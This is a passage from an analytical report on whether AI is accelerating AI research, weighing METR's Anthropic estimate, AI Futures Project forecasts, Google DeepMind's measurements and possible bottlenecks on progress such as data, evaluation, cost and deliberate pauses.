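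Different ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The tests mostly have clear answers, and general-purpose models are strongest on that kind of task. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The 80% figure depends heavily on that evidence.

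*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the estimate, if right, implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Suppose more computing power and better software each used to contribute half of progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, software has to improve three times as fast. If software research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, tripling its speed takes nine times the labour.

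Cotra raises her own estimate to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The calculation also magnifies any error in its starting figure. If total progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software has to improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 3.2 times the labour instead of nine times.

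Public records of algorithmic improvement hadn't shown a comparable change by August. A METR note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), examined several long series of such records, including contests to train a small language model or an image program as fast as possible. AI had contributed to both contests, but the pace of improvement didn't clearly change in either. The note called this "somewhat of a puzzle", because AI had done very well on individual optimisation problems. The records come from small public projects, so they might not reflect an acceleration inside a company with better models and far more computers.

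### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during that year. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment, forecasts two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

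All the forecasters expect the first milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that the second will come before 2028. These forecasts imply that, in many of the futures they imagine, the second milestone follows the first within months. The second milestone is roughly the top of the human range in every skill, so superintelligence, as defined in this report, would take somewhat longer. In one simple model they cite, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain the feedback.

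An earlier estimate from the same group was slower. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, going from fully automated programming to superintelligence would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. That is still far shorter than the seven or eight years chess programs took to get from grandmaster level to the human record.

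The November forecast for the first milestone rests on several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
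| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The number in the last row comes from Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate (80% of METR's 90% increase is 72%). The dates agree fairly well, but the methods mostly draw on data from the same company over the same period. If METR's figure is too high or Anthropic is unusual, several of the dates will be wrong.

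The earliest date also depends on an assumption about *research taste*, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In the median run behind that date, AI matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the models' failure to design useful tests for METR. Current models look weakest at judgement, though one kind of task isn't enough to show that the assumption is wrong.

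The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed little. Even the most aggressive version of the August model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Someone who trusted that figure would need evidence favouring a speed-up that large by at least 24 to 1 to consider it as likely as not. The forecasters instead concluded that their model was wrong, and they haven't settled on an explanation. Both reactions are reasonable, but if the model was wrong, its dates are harder to trust after only one adjustment.

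The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. But he too thinks that AI able to take over AI research would quickly lead to AI that is better at everything else. These forecasters disagree mostly about when the fast period starts, and much less about how long it lasts.

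### What Google DeepMind found in its own work

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory published its measurements in October alongside a new model, which is covered in Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

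The 88% figure is compatible with either a small or a large speed-up, because it covers the share of changes that involve a person but not how long the person spends on them. If all changes take equal effort, and people spend as long as before on the 88% and no time on the rest, they finish their work 1.14 times as fast (1/0.88). If AI also halves the human time on each of the 88%, they finish about 2.3 times as fast. The steady index is therefore stronger evidence against acceleration than the 88%.

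A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more like Anthropic when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which describes the interview, uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. A laboratory could meet this loose definition without progressing any faster overall, for example if AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of research. It could also release models more often without improving them faster.

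Both laboratories may be right about themselves. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, is what we might expect if Anthropic had sped up more than the others. The two companies also use different indexes, and Kavukcuoglu gave no number to compare with the October measurements. On this evidence, AI is probably speeding up research in at least one leading laboratory, but it is too early to say that the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

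### Bottlenecks that depend on people

Genewein and colleagues discuss several things that could slow AI down after it reaches human level, including a shortage of data, rising costs, research that gets harder, the difficulty of evaluating AI's work, deliberate slowdown, and AI's possible inability to form new concepts of its own (discussed earlier). Most of these could slow AI at any level, but data and evaluation depend more on people.

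A shortage of data matters most near human level, because the data is largely a record of what people can do. Genewein and colleagues think training on AI's own attempts may overcome the shortage "relatively smoothly", but this will be much harder for skills where a computer can't check the answers.

*Evaluation* depends even more on people, since human judgement is often the only test of whether work is good. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI's ideas as the new bottleneck in science, and Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into the same problem with their own groups of agents. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. These scientists still came out ahead unless checking used up all the time they had saved, but their progress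 now depended partly on how fast they could read that output.

Machine checking removes most of that delay. Translating OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into a form a computer could verify, and then verifying it, took 17 hours. Nobody could judge a business strategy that quickly, and its results might take years to appear. Slow evaluation is therefore a good reason to expect AI to stay near human level for a long time in some skills but only briefly in others.

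Limits on individual models matter less if developers can run many more of them. *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), 新智元's Chinese account of the Google DeepMind report, gives the example of a thousand copies of a human-level system. If the number developers could run grew tenfold a year, there would be 100 million after five years, though the copies would also produce far more work for someone to judge.

### Bottlenecks that could arise at any level

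Cost will matter because hardware spending can't keep growing 2.5 times a year. At that rate, $100 billion a year would grow more than 9,500-fold in ten years, to several times the output of the world economy. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, instead of about 11. An increase that now takes one year would take about 1.6, so if moving from human level to far beyond it would otherwise take five years, it would take eight. The delay could be longer, because developers also need computers to find better algorithms.

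Reaching human level seems more likely to increase investment in AI than to reduce it. A program that could replace expensive workers would bring in money to pay for the next one, and developers would still want better AI for science, weapons and AI research, where even a small lead is valuable. Cost could matter more near human level for routine work, because once a program does ordinary tax returns as well as the best adviser, most clients have little reason to pay for a better one.

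*Harder research* is the d in the growth equation, and it can also nearly stop progress at any level. If anything, reaching human level should ease this bottleneck for a while, because a laboratory can then add AI researchers much faster than it can hire people. The bottleneck would return if the supply of labour grew faster than the supply of computers, as in the slower column of the table.

*Deliberate slowdown* is the only one of these that people could use to aim for a chosen level of AI ability. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher's goals match what people want. Some companies already have thresholds that could trigger extra precautions. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated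 progress, and she thinks it has already met it.

If a pause began when AI matched the best AI researchers, AI would stay near human level at AI research, but it would be far better than people at arithmetic and perhaps still worse at noticing hidden divorces. The pause would also become harder to enforce over time. If hardware kept improving by 50% a year and algorithms did not improve, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $130 million after five years. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, it would cost about half a million dollars, and far more organisations could afford to break the agreement.
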